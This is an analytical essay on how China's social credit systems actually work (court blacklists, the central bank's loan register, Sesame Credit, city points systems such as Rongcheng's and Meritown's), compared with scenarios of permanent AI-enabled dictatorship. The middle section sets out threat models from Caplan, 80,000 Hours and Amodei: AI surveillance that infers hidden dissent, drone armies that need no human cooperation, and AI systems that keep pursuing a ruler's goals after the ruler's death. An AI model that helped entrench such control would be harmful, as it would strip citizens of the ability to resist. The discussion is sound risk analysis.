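# Chinese Social Credit Compared with Scenarios of Permanent AI-Enabled Dictatorship

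## What Chinese social credit is

Social credit (*shehui xinyong*) is the Chinese government's name for a group of separate systems that record whether people, companies and officials behave in a "trustworthy" way and reward or punish them accordingly. Most of the records are legal or financial, such as unpaid court judgments, tax offences, safety violations and overdue loans. The term has no fixed definition in national policy documents, and officials have used it for anything from the ability to repay a loan to honesty in general.

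Outside China, people usually take "social credit" to mean a single number that an algorithm gives every citizen from camera footage and internet records, which is not what it means in China. Brussee's *China's social credit score* quotes parliamentary debates in Europe and online commentary in which speakers call social credit "the beginning of slavery". Writers on advanced AI often cite social credit as an early form of the control that such AI might give a dictatorship. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the systems do, which is less well known than the idea of a single number.

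Social scoring means rating people by their conduct. Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, has prohibited AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, where the score leads to unfavourable treatment in unrelated settings or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. Lenders may still use AI to judge whether a customer will repay, though the EU regulates this credit scoring as high-risk (Kuo, 2024, *Social Credit System in China*). The prohibition applies only where a score leads to a penalty, but in China the two are often separate. A debtor on a court's list can lose the right to buy a plane ticket without having been scored, and a city resident can have a score that carries no penalty.

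### Four kinds of system

SCCEI, a Stanford University centre that studies the Chinese economy, divides social credit into four types in *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*. This division is the most useful one for a newcomer because each type has its own operator and data.

Blacklists are the most forceful type. Courts and regulators publish the names of people and firms that have committed serious violations in the fields they oversee. The best known is the Supreme People's Court's public list, begun in 2013, of people and firms that are able to comply with judgments but refuse to. Being listed matters because of joint punishment, the rule that an offence recorded by one agency brings restrictions from many others. Officials have a slogan for this, roughly that whoever breaks trust in one place will face restrictions everywhere. Kuo cites a count by the legal scholar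 Peng Chun, who found 226 kinds of conduct that trigger joint punishment in the agreements between central agencies. Of these, 214 were already illegal and the other 12 were breaches of contract. The lists cover few people. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin-based China research institute MERICS, found that the 28 cities the government had chosen as models had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 per cent of their combined population. Court debtors made up between 70 and 90 per cent of the entries.

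The central bank's financial credit register is the type of social credit most similar to systems in other countries. It holds the borrowing records of people and companies. Horsley points out in *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* (late 2018) that the register's standard report contains no score, although the central bank's credit centre offers financial scores as a separate product.

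Technology firms issue commercial scores. The main one is Sesame Credit, which Alibaba's financial affiliate offers to users of its payment platform. Customers opt in, and a good score brings them easier credit and perks on various platforms. Unlike the state's blacklists, the score takes shopping and social behaviour into account.

Finally, municipal points systems add and deduct points for listed acts by residents. They come closest to the foreign picture of social credit, but they are rare. SCCEI counts 19 among about 330 cities, Kuo counts at least 21 for May 2019, and Horsley wrote of "a few dozen towns and cities", which presumably includes smaller places. Counting every social credit "model city" or "model district" would overstate the number, because the title does not imply a points system. The central government awarded it 130 times between 2017 and 2023, by Kuo's list, and MERICS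 found that the first 28 holders relied mainly on lists, which a person is either on or not on.

The central bank records missed loan payments, the courts record refusals to pay court-ordered damages, and a municipal office records littering if the city has a points system that covers it. Institutions do share some information. The city in SCCEI's study, for example, takes data from banks and the traffic police. But no office combines all four kinds of record into one judgment of a person.

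Companies are the main target. According to MERICS, the systems deal with individuals largely over debt repayment, while a company's file contains its registration details, permits, penalties, any irregularities, and any listing on a blacklist or a "red list" of the trustworthy. Much of this is public. In Asia Society's *The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!*, Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, describes an app that wholesale markets use to check whether a vendor has a penalty on record. Regulators also give companies something like a score. Brussee describes a plan to grade companies nationwide from A to D, with the grade determining how closely inspectors watch a firm. He doubts that such grades reveal much, since Alibaba held the highest possible score in its home province of Zhejiang while the central government was pursuing it for monopolistic behaviour. The emphasis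 on business has lasted. In China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026), the tax administration reports that more businesses are creditworthy and more companies are repairing their records.

Social credit also targets government agencies, mostly for unpaid debts and broken contracts. The only exemption MERICS lists is for organisations of the Communist Party. Individual officials are not exempt, and in the city SCCEI describes, government staff face closer scrutiny than ordinary residents, including for playing cards at work.

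### From bank lending to "sincerity"

Social credit began as a response to a lending problem in the early 1990s, when many Chinese people and small firms, especially in the countryside, had no documented financial history that banks could use to assess loan applications. MERICS traces the policy to attempts in those years to build personal credit ratings. Knight's doctoral thesis at Leiden University, *Trust is good, control is better* (2025), dates research on social credit as such to the late 1990s, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and its first mention by a top leader to the Party Congress of 2002. The planners were worried about fraud, counterfeit goods and unpaid debts, and they borrowed the idea of a central record of past conduct from economies that run on credit. Such a record helps others predict risk and gives people who know about it a reason to behave. The aims in the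 State Council General Office's *Some Opinions Concerning the Construction of a Social Credit System* (2007) were still to improve the "Socialist market economy system" and to build a "harmonious society".

Knight describes a run of scandals in 2008, including one in which infant formula containing melamine killed six babies and put 54,000 others in hospital. Party thinkers saw such cases as signs of a moral crisis as well as weak regulation, and in the early 2010s they extended social credit beyond finance to cover government, the courts and society at large. The joint conference through which ministries coordinate the policy broadened too. Kuo records 14 members in 2007, mostly economic bodies such as the finance and commerce ministries, and 35 by 2012. The new members included the Supreme People's Court, the Party's discipline inspectors and its propaganda department.

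In June 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the founding document of the present policy, the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System*. The outline covers "sincerity" in government affairs, commerce and society, and the credibility of the judiciary. By 2020 the government was to have basic laws and standards in place, credit records covering the whole of society, and working mechanisms for reward and punishment. Departments were to set up blacklists and share information so that people who broke trust would "meet with difficulty at every step". Most of the text concerns mundane matters such as product quality, tax, prices and government borrowing.

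Brussee writes that the main blueprints made no reference to large-scale scoring of individuals. That is true of a general score, but at least one passage in the outline suggests rating individuals. In a paragraph on the internet, the State Council called for evaluating users' online behaviour and for files that would "record their credit rank", with blacklists for those who spread rumours. The State Council referred to scoring more directly in late 2016, when, as Brussee notes, it proposed to "explore" a system of personal integrity scores. Cities were by then trying out their own scores. The central authorities tolerated these experiments for some years, but by 2019 they had turned against the idea and told cities that scores could not serve as grounds for penalties.

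### The score that does not exist

Foreign reporters focused on the year 2020. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017), drawing on an article in Wired UK, reported that China would launch in 2020 a system for rating its citizens' trustworthiness, and described the 2014 outline as a plan for a national "trust score". In October 2018, US Vice President Mike Pence spoke of "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life".

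China has no national social credit score for individuals. Horsley said so in 2018, MERICS and Brussee after the 2020 deadline had passed without one, and Kuo in 2024. All drew on the regulations themselves, and MERICS also used a database of some 1,450 national and provincial documents. Yicai's *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), a November editorial in a Chinese financial news outlet, describes the newest policy, a national list of rewards under which departments, each in its own field, certify 25 categories of trustworthy people and organisations. The benefits range from fewer inspections to easier boarding at airports. They include extra points in official credit evaluations, so some grading remains, but the scheme relies on certificates from many departments and does not give each citizen a common score.

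Careful readers came to believe, mistakenly, in a national score that tracks everything and punishes everywhere by combining features of separate, real programmes. Sesame Credit was a score that looked at shopping habits, and it used the same word, *xinyong*, as the government. Horsley notes that foreign writers often took this private programme for a forerunner of the official one. City pilots deducted points for littering or jaywalking. The blacklists had nationwide reach, and the outline set a deadline.

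Confusing terms contributed to the mistake. The government gives every company and organisation an 18-digit "unified social credit code", and uses the identity card number for individuals. The code only identifies its holder, but its name suggests a rating. An English-language report in China Daily (2014) announced a system "to assess individuals and government agencies" and then mentioned coding by identity number, so a reader could easily confuse the two. Horsley adds that translators often render the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring", which makes the central bank's loan records sound like scores in English.

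China watches its population on a vast scale through cameras and internet monitoring, and many writers assumed that this data fed social credit. Jeremy Daum, a legal scholar at Yale who runs a translation site for Chinese law, told the Asia Society that he saw no sign of agencies pooling surveillance data for this purpose. The records used were administrative ones that already existed, often in ordinary spreadsheets. He argues on Verfassungsblog that "social credit" should not be used as shorthand for everything the Chinese government does with data.

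Correcting exaggerated accounts of social credit can lead to understating its role in repression. In *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, Yu and Creemers call social credit mainly a financial and compliance tool, and report that attempts to embed it in everyday life failed, often after public protest. But a tool for enforcing laws also enforces repressive ones, and officials have used it this way without needing a score or AI. MERICS reports that officials in Inner Mongolia threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school over compulsory teaching in Mandarin. In the city of Anqing, officials blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" by posting a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient.

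### Who runs it

The State Council sets the direction, and two bodies under it lead the work. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, oversees the model cities and is responsible for the blacklists and joint punishment across agencies. One of its subdivisions runs the central databases. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, keeps the financial credit register and decides which private firms may work as credit reporting agencies. Kuo treats the two bodies' work as distinct tracks, one for governing society and one for finance.

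The Supreme People's Court wrote the rules for the court blacklist, and courts throughout the country upload names to its database. City governments design and run the points systems and choose which acts count. In the city SCCEI studied, a local office does this under the mayor and the local Party secretary. MERICS counts 47 institutions involved in the policy, including every ministry and regulator with a part in it, "with partly conflicting intentions".

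The central government has been trying to stop departments and localities from adding their own punishments. Yicai reports that the NDRC and the central bank issued a national list of permitted punishments for this purpose in March 2026, and that new NDRC rules on credit repair, the procedure for removing a negative record, took effect in April. China still had no general social credit law in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. Other programmes, most of them under the police, carry out political surveillance, and MERICS judges these to be far more invasive than social credit.

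Chinese social credit consists of a set of blacklists, a loan register, a payment company's score and the points systems of about twenty cities. People who cite China as a preview of permanent dictatorship have these systems in mind, though not always accurately. In the durable-control scenario, advanced AI lets a dictatorship suppress all opposition and last indefinitely. To get there, a state would have to record what people do, combine the records, and judge and punish people based on them. It would also have to command force without human cooperation and outlast its ruler. The question for this comparison is which of these steps the Chinese systems perform.

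## What the durable-control scenario requires

The idea that a dictatorship could become permanent is older than modern AI. The economist Bryan Caplan set it out in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He asked whether the worst regimes of the twentieth century were bound to end or whether the world got lucky. He concluded that they could have lasted much longer, and that better surveillance would have made little difference.

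### Why past regimes ended

Caplan wrote about totalitarian regimes, which try to remake how people live and think through an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the economy. Authoritarian governments have less ambitious aims and have often lasted a long time. He classified China after Mao as authoritarian.

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies, and Caplan saw no serious opposition at home that could have removed Hitler. The Soviet Union and Maoist China changed course because new leaders took over, not because their systems had stopped working. Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect privatised farming, and Gorbachev began moderate reforms that snowballed. All three had risen through their country's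 Communist Party before softening its methods.

In Caplan's account, such people lose faith because they can see that life is better elsewhere, and high officials see the most of other countries. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from the rest of the world and may fall so far behind that foreign powers can remove it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no richer neighbours, so Caplan considered world government the main political danger.

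Surveillance does little to solve the problem of succession. The telescreen in Orwell's *1984*, a television that watches its viewers, would make dissent easier to root out, but the Soviet Union after Stalin kept its people in fear without one, by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to such a regime, Caplan wrote, came from "closet sceptics within the party", and a camera does not reveal doubts that an ambitious official never voices. Brain scans could expose these sceptics, genetic tests could keep independent-minded people out of the party, and life extension could make successors unnecessary. In Econlib's *what the future* (2005), a blog post about the chapter, Caplan named the great technological danger as "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

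Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. His figure drops to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 per cent if it falls to one. He admitted that this was guesswork. He also had little historical evidence to draw on, since the countries of the Soviet bloc collapsed so close together that he treated them as a single case.

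### A chain of unlikely steps

Later writers saw AI, rather than Caplan's brain scans and genetics, as the technology that could make a dictatorship last. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI persuasion, surveillance and autonomous weapons could together allow small groups to "lock in" their control over society, perhaps permanently. Lock-in means that an important feature of society becomes very unlikely to change for a very long time.

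*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on which global problems to spend their careers on, says a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, come to dominate all or much of the world, and entrench itself indefinitely. The first step is clearly possible, because totalitarian regimes have existed before and about half of the world's countries are autocracies of some kind. No state has come near the second. Even the British Empire at its peak held only about a quarter of the world's land and people. Three forces have always prevented the third: competition from other states, resistance at home, and failed succession.

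AI might weaken three obstacles to a permanent dictatorship: foreign rivals, domestic resistance and succession. A state with far better AI than its rivals could conquer or intimidate them, then watch for anyone catching up. At home, surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement while it was still small, and autonomous weapons could crush it. 80,000 Hours suggests that a ruler could solve succession by directing an AI system to keep pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death and giving it control of the armed forces and the surveillance network. The system could run in many copies and use error correction to keep its goals from drifting.

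80,000 Hours estimates the risk over roughly the next century by multiplying three guesses. It gives a 25 per cent chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25 per cent chance that some leader or group then tries it, and a 5 per cent chance that the attempt succeeds:

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.05 ≈ 0.003

The estimated probability of this scenario is about 0.3 per cent, which 80,000 Hours reports as "below 1%". It describes the path as "multiple unlikely steps" because a would-be permanent dictator has to solve hard technical problems, overcome resistance from citizens and other countries, and prevent every later change that could weaken the regime's control. Failing at any one of these would end the attempt. The estimate is also low because 80,000 Hours expects people to fight back, and it would be higher if people assumed the danger was small and did nothing.

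Caplan's 5 per cent covers ten centuries. Spread evenly, that is about half a per cent per century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, since both are guesses and 80,000 Hours knew of Caplan's.

The 25 per cent chance that someone tries seems too low. 80,000 Hours itself lists rulers who tried to put off death, among them several Chinese emperors, Kim Il-Sung of North Korea, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, who turned to state-funded research. If a method of permanent rule existed, somebody would very probably use it. Replacing the 25 per cent with near certainty raises the overall probability to a little over 1 per cent.

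For China, the 5 per cent chance of success matters more, because it covers both gaining an advantage over the rest of the world and becoming entrenched at home. 80,000 Hours also describes a case called "One country is lost", in which a totalitarian government in one large country uses surveillance and AI, perhaps bought or copied, to control its own population indefinitely. Such a government doesn't need to dominate other countries first, so its chance of success is probably higher than 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours thinks that control of one very powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. People who cite China as a preview usually mean something like this single-country case.

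80,000 Hours ranked stable totalitarianism as an "emerging challenge", below its top priorities. Its later profile, *Extreme power concentration*, covers the wider danger that a few people, in a company or any kind of government, use AI to take power from everyone else, and ranks it among the most pressing problems in the world. The profile argues that large undertakings have always needed many people, who have to be persuaded that the work is at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. A small group with a workforce of AI systems could carry out large undertakings without so many people.

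### Four tools that replace people

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. An AI-enabled autocracy would not have those limits. He is describing AI models that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work on their own for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies.

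He names four tools. With autonomous weapons, a state could send out millions or billions of armed drones to defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen around. With AI surveillance, it could break into most computer systems and make sense of everything people write to each other. It might then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Propaganda would come from personal AI agents that get to know their users over years and gradually shape their opinions. The last tool is strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck" that would plan diplomacy and military strategy and work out how best to use the other three.

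Amodei's greatest fear about drone armies is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". A dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs many people to obey, and commanders have sometimes refused. A handful of people could run a drone army without needing anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei says he is not claiming these outcomes are certain or even likely. His least supported claim is that AI could list silent dissenters. He calls this "frighteningly plausible" but gives no evidence that a model can tell what people think when they carefully hide it. He also has a commercial interest in his conclusion that democracies should not sell advanced chips to China, since that policy would hold back his company's Chinese competitors. That interest does not make him wrong, and much of the argument agrees with what 80,000 Hours wrote without such an interest.

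Amodei and Caplan disagree about whether one country could use AI to rule the world. Caplan thought that modern communications would spread any such breakthrough before its owner could exploit it. Amodei replies, in effect, that each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leading country may extend its lead. They agree, however, that control could last without being global. Both point to Orwell's world of three rival dictatorships, which Caplan thought would be stable because officials in each would see nothing better abroad. Amodei adds that ordinary people would have no powerful AI of their own to help them resist.

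China's record so far gives some reason for doubt. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) reports that recorded protests in China have kept increasing while digital control has deepened. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country and ended in open criticism of the national leadership, despite heavy censorship. A count of protests does not show that any of them endangered the government, and Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may have prevented others. But they also describe how much the Party still relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, the human helpers that Amodei expects AI to replace.

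### How social credit became an example

Amodei believes the Chinese Communist Party has the "clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism. As evidence he cites China's AI industry, its autocratic government and its surveillance, particularly of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in Xinjiang. He does not mention social credit in making this case, although many others who write about AI and repression do, and they often describe a system that does not exist.

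*The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, lists facial recognition, voice recognition, DNA collection and a nationwide social credit system "intended to assess the conduct of every Chinese citizen". As a description of official ambition, this had some basis in the 2014 outline. The account in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) is harder to defend. It likens social credit to an episode of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*, links it to Sesame Credit, and says that buying video games can lower a person's score and lead to bans from flights and hotels. This conflates the courts' penalty for unpaid judgments with a company's voluntary score based on shopping data.

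Such descriptions have continued to appear despite the corrections. In June 2026 Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, gave "China's Social Credit System" as an example of AI for mass surveillance that collects and classifies large amounts of data "for behavioral scoring". Their only source for this is a 2018 article. Their own research is more careful. It covers six systems in six countries, chosen only from those with credible evidence of AI, and the Chinese one is a police platform in Xinjiang. They report that even there, officials used simple rules, not machine-learning predictions, to decide whom to detain. Their findings do not cover social credit, and Bernard's (2026) summary of the study, *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, does not mention it.

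Carrozza and colleagues also write that "a social credit system tracks behaviour across domains", in an article that otherwise warns against overrating digital control. Writers apparently no longer check this example because it is so familiar.

Correcting the social credit example does not refute the scenario, because neither Amodei's four tools nor the three steps of 80,000 Hours depend on social credit. But many readers take social credit as proof that China has already built the first part of the system of control the scenario requires.

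### Six requirements

To suppress all opposition, a state must keep linked records of what people do, detect disloyalty in those records, and punish it. In Amodei's argument, the state also needs force that works even when people refuse to help it. To last indefinitely, the regime must also survive the ruler's rivals and the ruler's death, which was Caplan's main concern.

| Requirement | Evidence that it is met | Evidence that it is not |
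|---|---|---|
| Record nearly everyone's conduct | Files cover the everyday and political conduct of most adults, with or without their consent | Files cover mainly people who break a rule, borrow money or sign up |
| Join the records | Agencies can see each other's records on a person in a form they can use | Agencies only exchange lists of names or answer single requests |
| Detect disloyalty, including what is unspoken | The system identifies people who hide their views, with few enough errors to act on | It reacts only to open acts, or flags too many loyal people |
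| Punish reliably and at scale | Nearly everyone flagged suffers a serious penalty, wherever they live | Penalties depend on local discretion, or people easily avoid them |
| Command force without human cooperation | The ruler can make arrests and put down a revolt after soldiers and police refuse | Some necessary step still depends on people who could refuse |
| Survive elite rivalry and succession | Control remains as strict after a challenge from rivals and a change of ruler | A rival or successor can relax or dismantle it |

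A state can be brutal without meeting most of these requirements. Stalin ruled until he died without linked databases or machines to make arrests. A system that fails one of the requirements lacks that part of the durable-control scenario, but it can still do serious harm.

Data integration means linking the records that different agencies hold on the same person, in a form all of them can use. An agency that receives a list of names from a court learns little more than who is on it. To infer someone's loyalties, the agency would need the underlying records and would have to be sure they belonged to that person.

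Detection is the hardest requirement to test. People in a dictatorship often hide their real opinions because voicing them is dangerous. This habit, which political scientists call preference falsification, deprives the state of the evidence it needs. Detectors also make errors. If 1 per cent of a million people secretly oppose the government, and a detector judges 95 per cent of people correctly, whether they are loyal or not, it will find 9,500 of the 10,000 opponents but also accuse 49,500 loyal people. About five in six of the accused will be innocent, and punishing them all would turn many of the state's supporters into enemies.

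The same errors matter much less when a party chooses its officials. If it has plenty of candidates for each senior post, it can reject everyone the detector flags and lose little. Caplan imagined using genetic tests this way. A detector too inaccurate to police the public could still help a regime with succession.

The importance of surveillance to the scenario depends largely on whether AI can infer people's hidden doubts from ordinary records. Caplan discounted surveillance because cameras miss those doubts. If AI can infer them, as Amodei expects, files on officials could serve the purpose Caplan gave to brain scans, and recording and combining data would help a regime outlast its founder. If it cannot, a state could watch everyone and still promote a reformer like Gorbachev.

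AI that can do most of a bureaucracy's clerical, analytical and supervisory work would help most with recording and combining information about people, and with detecting and punishing disobedience. Commanding force also requires weapons and machines that can act in the physical world.

The six requirements leave out foreign rivals, which Caplan considered one of the main checks on totalitarian rule, because social credit has no bearing on whether other countries can outgrow China or defeat it in a war. A government that met all six would control its own population unless other countries brought it down.

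## How city points systems record and score behaviour

In a city points system, someone must first notice and report what a resident did. An office then looks the act up in a list of rules, adds or subtracts points, and grades the resident on the total. Blacklists and loan registers cover people who break rules or borrow money, but a points system scores every adult in the city and may count how they treat their parents or where they leave their rubbish. It is therefore the part of social credit most likely to record nearly everyone's conduct and detect disloyalty, two requirements of durable control.

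### Suining in 2010

Officials in Suining, a county in the eastern province of Jiangsu, began scoring residents in January 2010. The county had one of the largest populations in Jiangsu and the lowest output per person. Its leaders partly blamed the residents, whom the county's Party committee described in a 2009 book as "fond of arguing, combative and highly litigious". According to Knight, officials prepared the scheme by going door to door, holding public meetings, collecting 5,000 questionnaires and revising the plan 19 times. A software company in Shenzhen set up the system for a reported 800,000 yuan, about $110,000.

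Each resident started with 1,000 points, and the rules listed 29 acts that changed the score. Residents lost 35 points for breaking the one-child policy or clashing with the officers who police street trading and similar matters, 50 for theft, traffic violations or offences against family morality, and 100 for spreading false information. Those with more than 970 points held grade A, and those with fewer than 600 held grade D. Kuo gives the boundary between B and C as 850.

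A single 35-point deduction could move someone with a clean record from A to B, but falling to D took much more. Four penalties for rumours, for example, would leave a resident on exactly 600 points, still a C, and a fifth would bring a D. Some penalties set the grade regardless of points. A prison sentence put a person in grade C for five years, and expulsion from the Party did so for three. The county intended to consider the grades when it issued licences, awarded contracts and gave out welfare.

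Officials had planned to publish results every quarter, but a few weeks in they decided to release interim figures to get more people interested. In mid-March the local paper, *Suining Today*, printed them on its front page. The tables listed 1,064 good acts and 1,926 bad ones, such as running a red light or having a second child, with the names, addresses and scores of the people responsible.

Suining county was proud enough of the scheme to give exclusive interviews to *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper known for its investigations. The paper's reporters wrote a scathing article, and journalists and academics across the country joined in the criticism. Some compared the grades to the "good citizen certificates" that Japanese forces issued in occupied China to identify possible resisters. Others noted that hardly anyone in Suining seemed to have heard of the scheme. The county published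 a 10,000-word defence and took it down within days.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Mistreanu (2018) writes in *Life Inside China's Social Credit Laboratory* that the authorities cancelled the pilot, while Kuo writes that they eventually abandoned the grades. Knight, drawing on Chinese press coverage, found that they kept the system, removed the deductions for a handful of acts, and refused to tell the press which ones. Knight's account is probably right, because it is more specific and addresses the English-language reports directly. If so, the outcry made Suining's officials more secretive but did not stop them. Kuo cites an official who admitted four years later that the system had been used far less widely than planned.

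### From the street to the file

Rongcheng, a coastal city in Shandong province, has the best-known points system. When Mistreanu visited, eight people in an office at city hall ran it for 740,000 adults. Everyone started with 1,000 points. Residents lost five points for a traffic ticket and gained 30 for a city-level award, given for heroism or for helping one's family through hard times. The office's deputy director, He Junning, said that every change in a score needed official documents behind it.

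This rule explains how eight people could score a whole city. Police had already seen the driver run the light and written the ticket, so the points office only had to look up how many points to deduct. But the office learned nothing about acts that no other agency had documented. Under the bands Kuo lists, a driver with a clean record would keep an A through eight tickets and drop to a B at the ninth, with 955 points. About 90 per cent of residents held an A, according to Mistreanu. Since everyone starts with that grade, it mostly showed that no agency had reported the resident to the office.

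Villages around Rongcheng keep handwritten records of behaviour that leaves no official trace. The South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system* describes Yang Qiuyun, one of ten "information gatherers" in the village of Jiakuang Majia. She walks around writing down what her neighbours do for the community. One man earned two points for spending eight hours putting up a basketball hoop, and another earned 30 for donating a television worth 3,000 yuan. Two villagers got ten points each for having a son in the army in Tibet. Every month Yang adds up the points on an old calculator, and the best scorers receive rice, cooking oil and cash. The work takes so much of her time that she has stopped farming.

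The village rules also deduct points for littering and for neglecting elderly parents, but Yang said nobody had lost a point in the year since the programme began. Someone probably littered in that time. Yang has to keep living among the people she records, so she has good reason to write down only their good deeds.

Even with digital equipment, people still have to report and judge behaviour. In Yangqiao, a village of 1,200 people, officials installed a touch screen that displays each resident's salary, cars, property and a score from 0 to 100. South China Morning Post's *The village testing China's social credit system* describes how villagers supply the information about conduct by going to the village hall to report themselves and their neighbours. Dedication to one's job earns three points, and littering in the river loses five.

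Liu's doctoral dissertation, *Governing Everything*, traces data through the points system of a northern Chinese city he calls Meritown. City officials rely on neighbourhood committees and other semi-official bodies, which collect information on some groups but not others. Officials also want to use the figures to prove that they govern well, which influences what gets recorded. Liu compares the data to a zoo because they describe a controlled environment and leave out the wild. A central government that relied on such data would see what its local staff had chosen to show it.

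### The Meritown rulebook

Liu and Akos Rona-Tas examined Meritown's rules in *Trusting by Numbers* (2025), which SCCEI summarises. Meritown has a million people, and its system covers a wider range of behaviour than any other in China. Liu and Rona-Tas worked from the city's 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and checked each offence against national legal databases to see whether it was already illegal. Between 2019 and 2022 they also observed three communities and conducted more than 100 interviews.

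Of the rulebook's 389 rules, 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it. Everyone starts with 1,000 points and a grade of A, on an eight-grade scale from AAA to D. Residents graded AAA get benefits such as a discount on heating, and police monitor those graded D. Residents can appeal online. About 66 per cent of the offences were already illegal, so roughly 90 of the penalties were for conduct that no law punished.

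Suppose a Meritown resident with 1,000 points abuses a relative. If someone reports it, the office deducts 50 points. The resident can earn them back by volunteering, but SCCEI gives two inconsistent rates. It lists 50 points for 300 hours, but also two points for every ten hours for ordinary residents, which would make it 250 hours. The city may credit hours in blocks, which would explain the difference. The resident needs between six and eight weeks of full-time unpaid work to get back to 1,000.

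If a court then convicts the same resident of drunk driving, their letter grade drops at once, regardless of points, as it does for any of 71 severe offences. In SCCEI's example, a driver drops from AAA to B. Someone with an A would presumably also drop to B, even though they still had 1,000 points.

A court would consider intent and circumstances, but the points table assigns a fixed number of points to each act and lets a good deed offset an unrelated bad one. Someone who loses points for abusing a relative and earns them all back by volunteering has the same score as a neighbour who did neither. An official looking for violent or disloyal people would learn more from the individual entries than from the total.

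The city can also change its scoring rules quickly. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Meritown's officials added a ten-point penalty for not wearing a mask and a 100-point reward for helping with disease control. At two points for ten hours, 100 points would otherwise take 500 hours of volunteering. The phone-based health codes that restricted people's movements were a separate system. Officials also added more rewards for volunteers during a civic engagement campaign. A dictatorship could find this flexibility useful because local officials can start punishing something new without waiting for a law, although they still need somebody to notice the behaviour.

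### Petitioners

Political acts make up 25 per cent of Meritown's 71 severe offences (about 18), more than any other category. According to SCCEI, 67 per cent of the political offences concern petitioning, in which people who have failed to get help from their local government appeal to higher authorities. If that percentage applies to the severe offences, about 12 of the 71 concern petitioning. Petitioning is legal, but local officials dislike it and often try to prevent it.

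Rongcheng's government issued rules on petitioners in July 2018. A person who pleads a case near the site of a major political meeting loses 50 points. Petitioning in "sensitive areas" of Beijing, or making trouble in a way that foreign media can use, brings an immediate D grade. A person who repeatedly complains through the online petition system loses ten points for each complaint that officials judge spiteful. The South China Morning Post reports that a man named Gao, who had sent more than 1,000 online letters about his mother's medical dispute, lost 950 points for 95 of them and received a D.

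These rules are the clearest case of political repression in the points systems, and Gao's punishment shows that officials applied them. But officials needed no skill to detect petitioners, because petitioners sign their complaints and send them to the government. Petitioners are not necessarily disloyal either, since asking Beijing to overrule a local official implies some faith that it might. The penalties protect local governments from embarrassment and may discourage others from complaining, but they do not identify people who silently oppose the Party.

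Other political and religious rules also depend on acts that somebody can see, so a believer who prays at home and tells nobody would lose no points under them. Suining deducted points for "cult activities". The South China Morning Post reports that officials in Yangqiao planned to deduct five points for practising Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, the same as for paying a loan late. Residents of First Morning Light, a neighbourhood of 5,100 families in Rongcheng, added their own penalty for illegally spreading religion.

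### Closer watch on officials

Most of Meritown's rules apply to everyone, but government and military staff face additional, more detailed ones. They can lose points for having a bad attitude towards the public, and schoolteachers lose 20 for working as private tutors. Public servants must also earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only points from volunteering have counted.

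The score matters more to state employees. Public institutions in Rongcheng required at least an A for permanent posts and a B for contractors such as security guards. A senior employee at the city's main hospital told the South China Morning Post that she drove more carefully because she would now lose points as well as money for a traffic violation. A taxi driver interviewed for the same article said the system had nothing to do with his life.

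A regime that wants to outlast its founder has to find the officials who no longer believe in it. A points score is poorly suited to finding them because it rewards visible obedience, and an ambitious sceptic can show as much of that as a believer. Someone hoping to rise through the Party and then reform it, as Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union, would have every reason to put in the volunteer hours. The yearly quota may even help such people by giving them an easy way to look loyal.

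### Approval and use

Genia Kostka, a political scientist at the Free University of Berlin, surveyed 2,209 internet users in China between February and April 2018. MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* reports that 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people approved most. Kostka suggests this was because they had the best access to the benefits, such as renting things without a deposit.

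Most of these respondents were not judging a city points system from experience. More than 80 per cent used a commercial score, usually Sesame Credit, while only 7 per cent believed they were part of a local government pilot. Among those who lived in a pilot area, only 11 per cent knew it. The 80 per cent approval rate therefore reflects opinions of a payment app's perks, and of punishing fraud in general, more than opinions of deducting points for littering.

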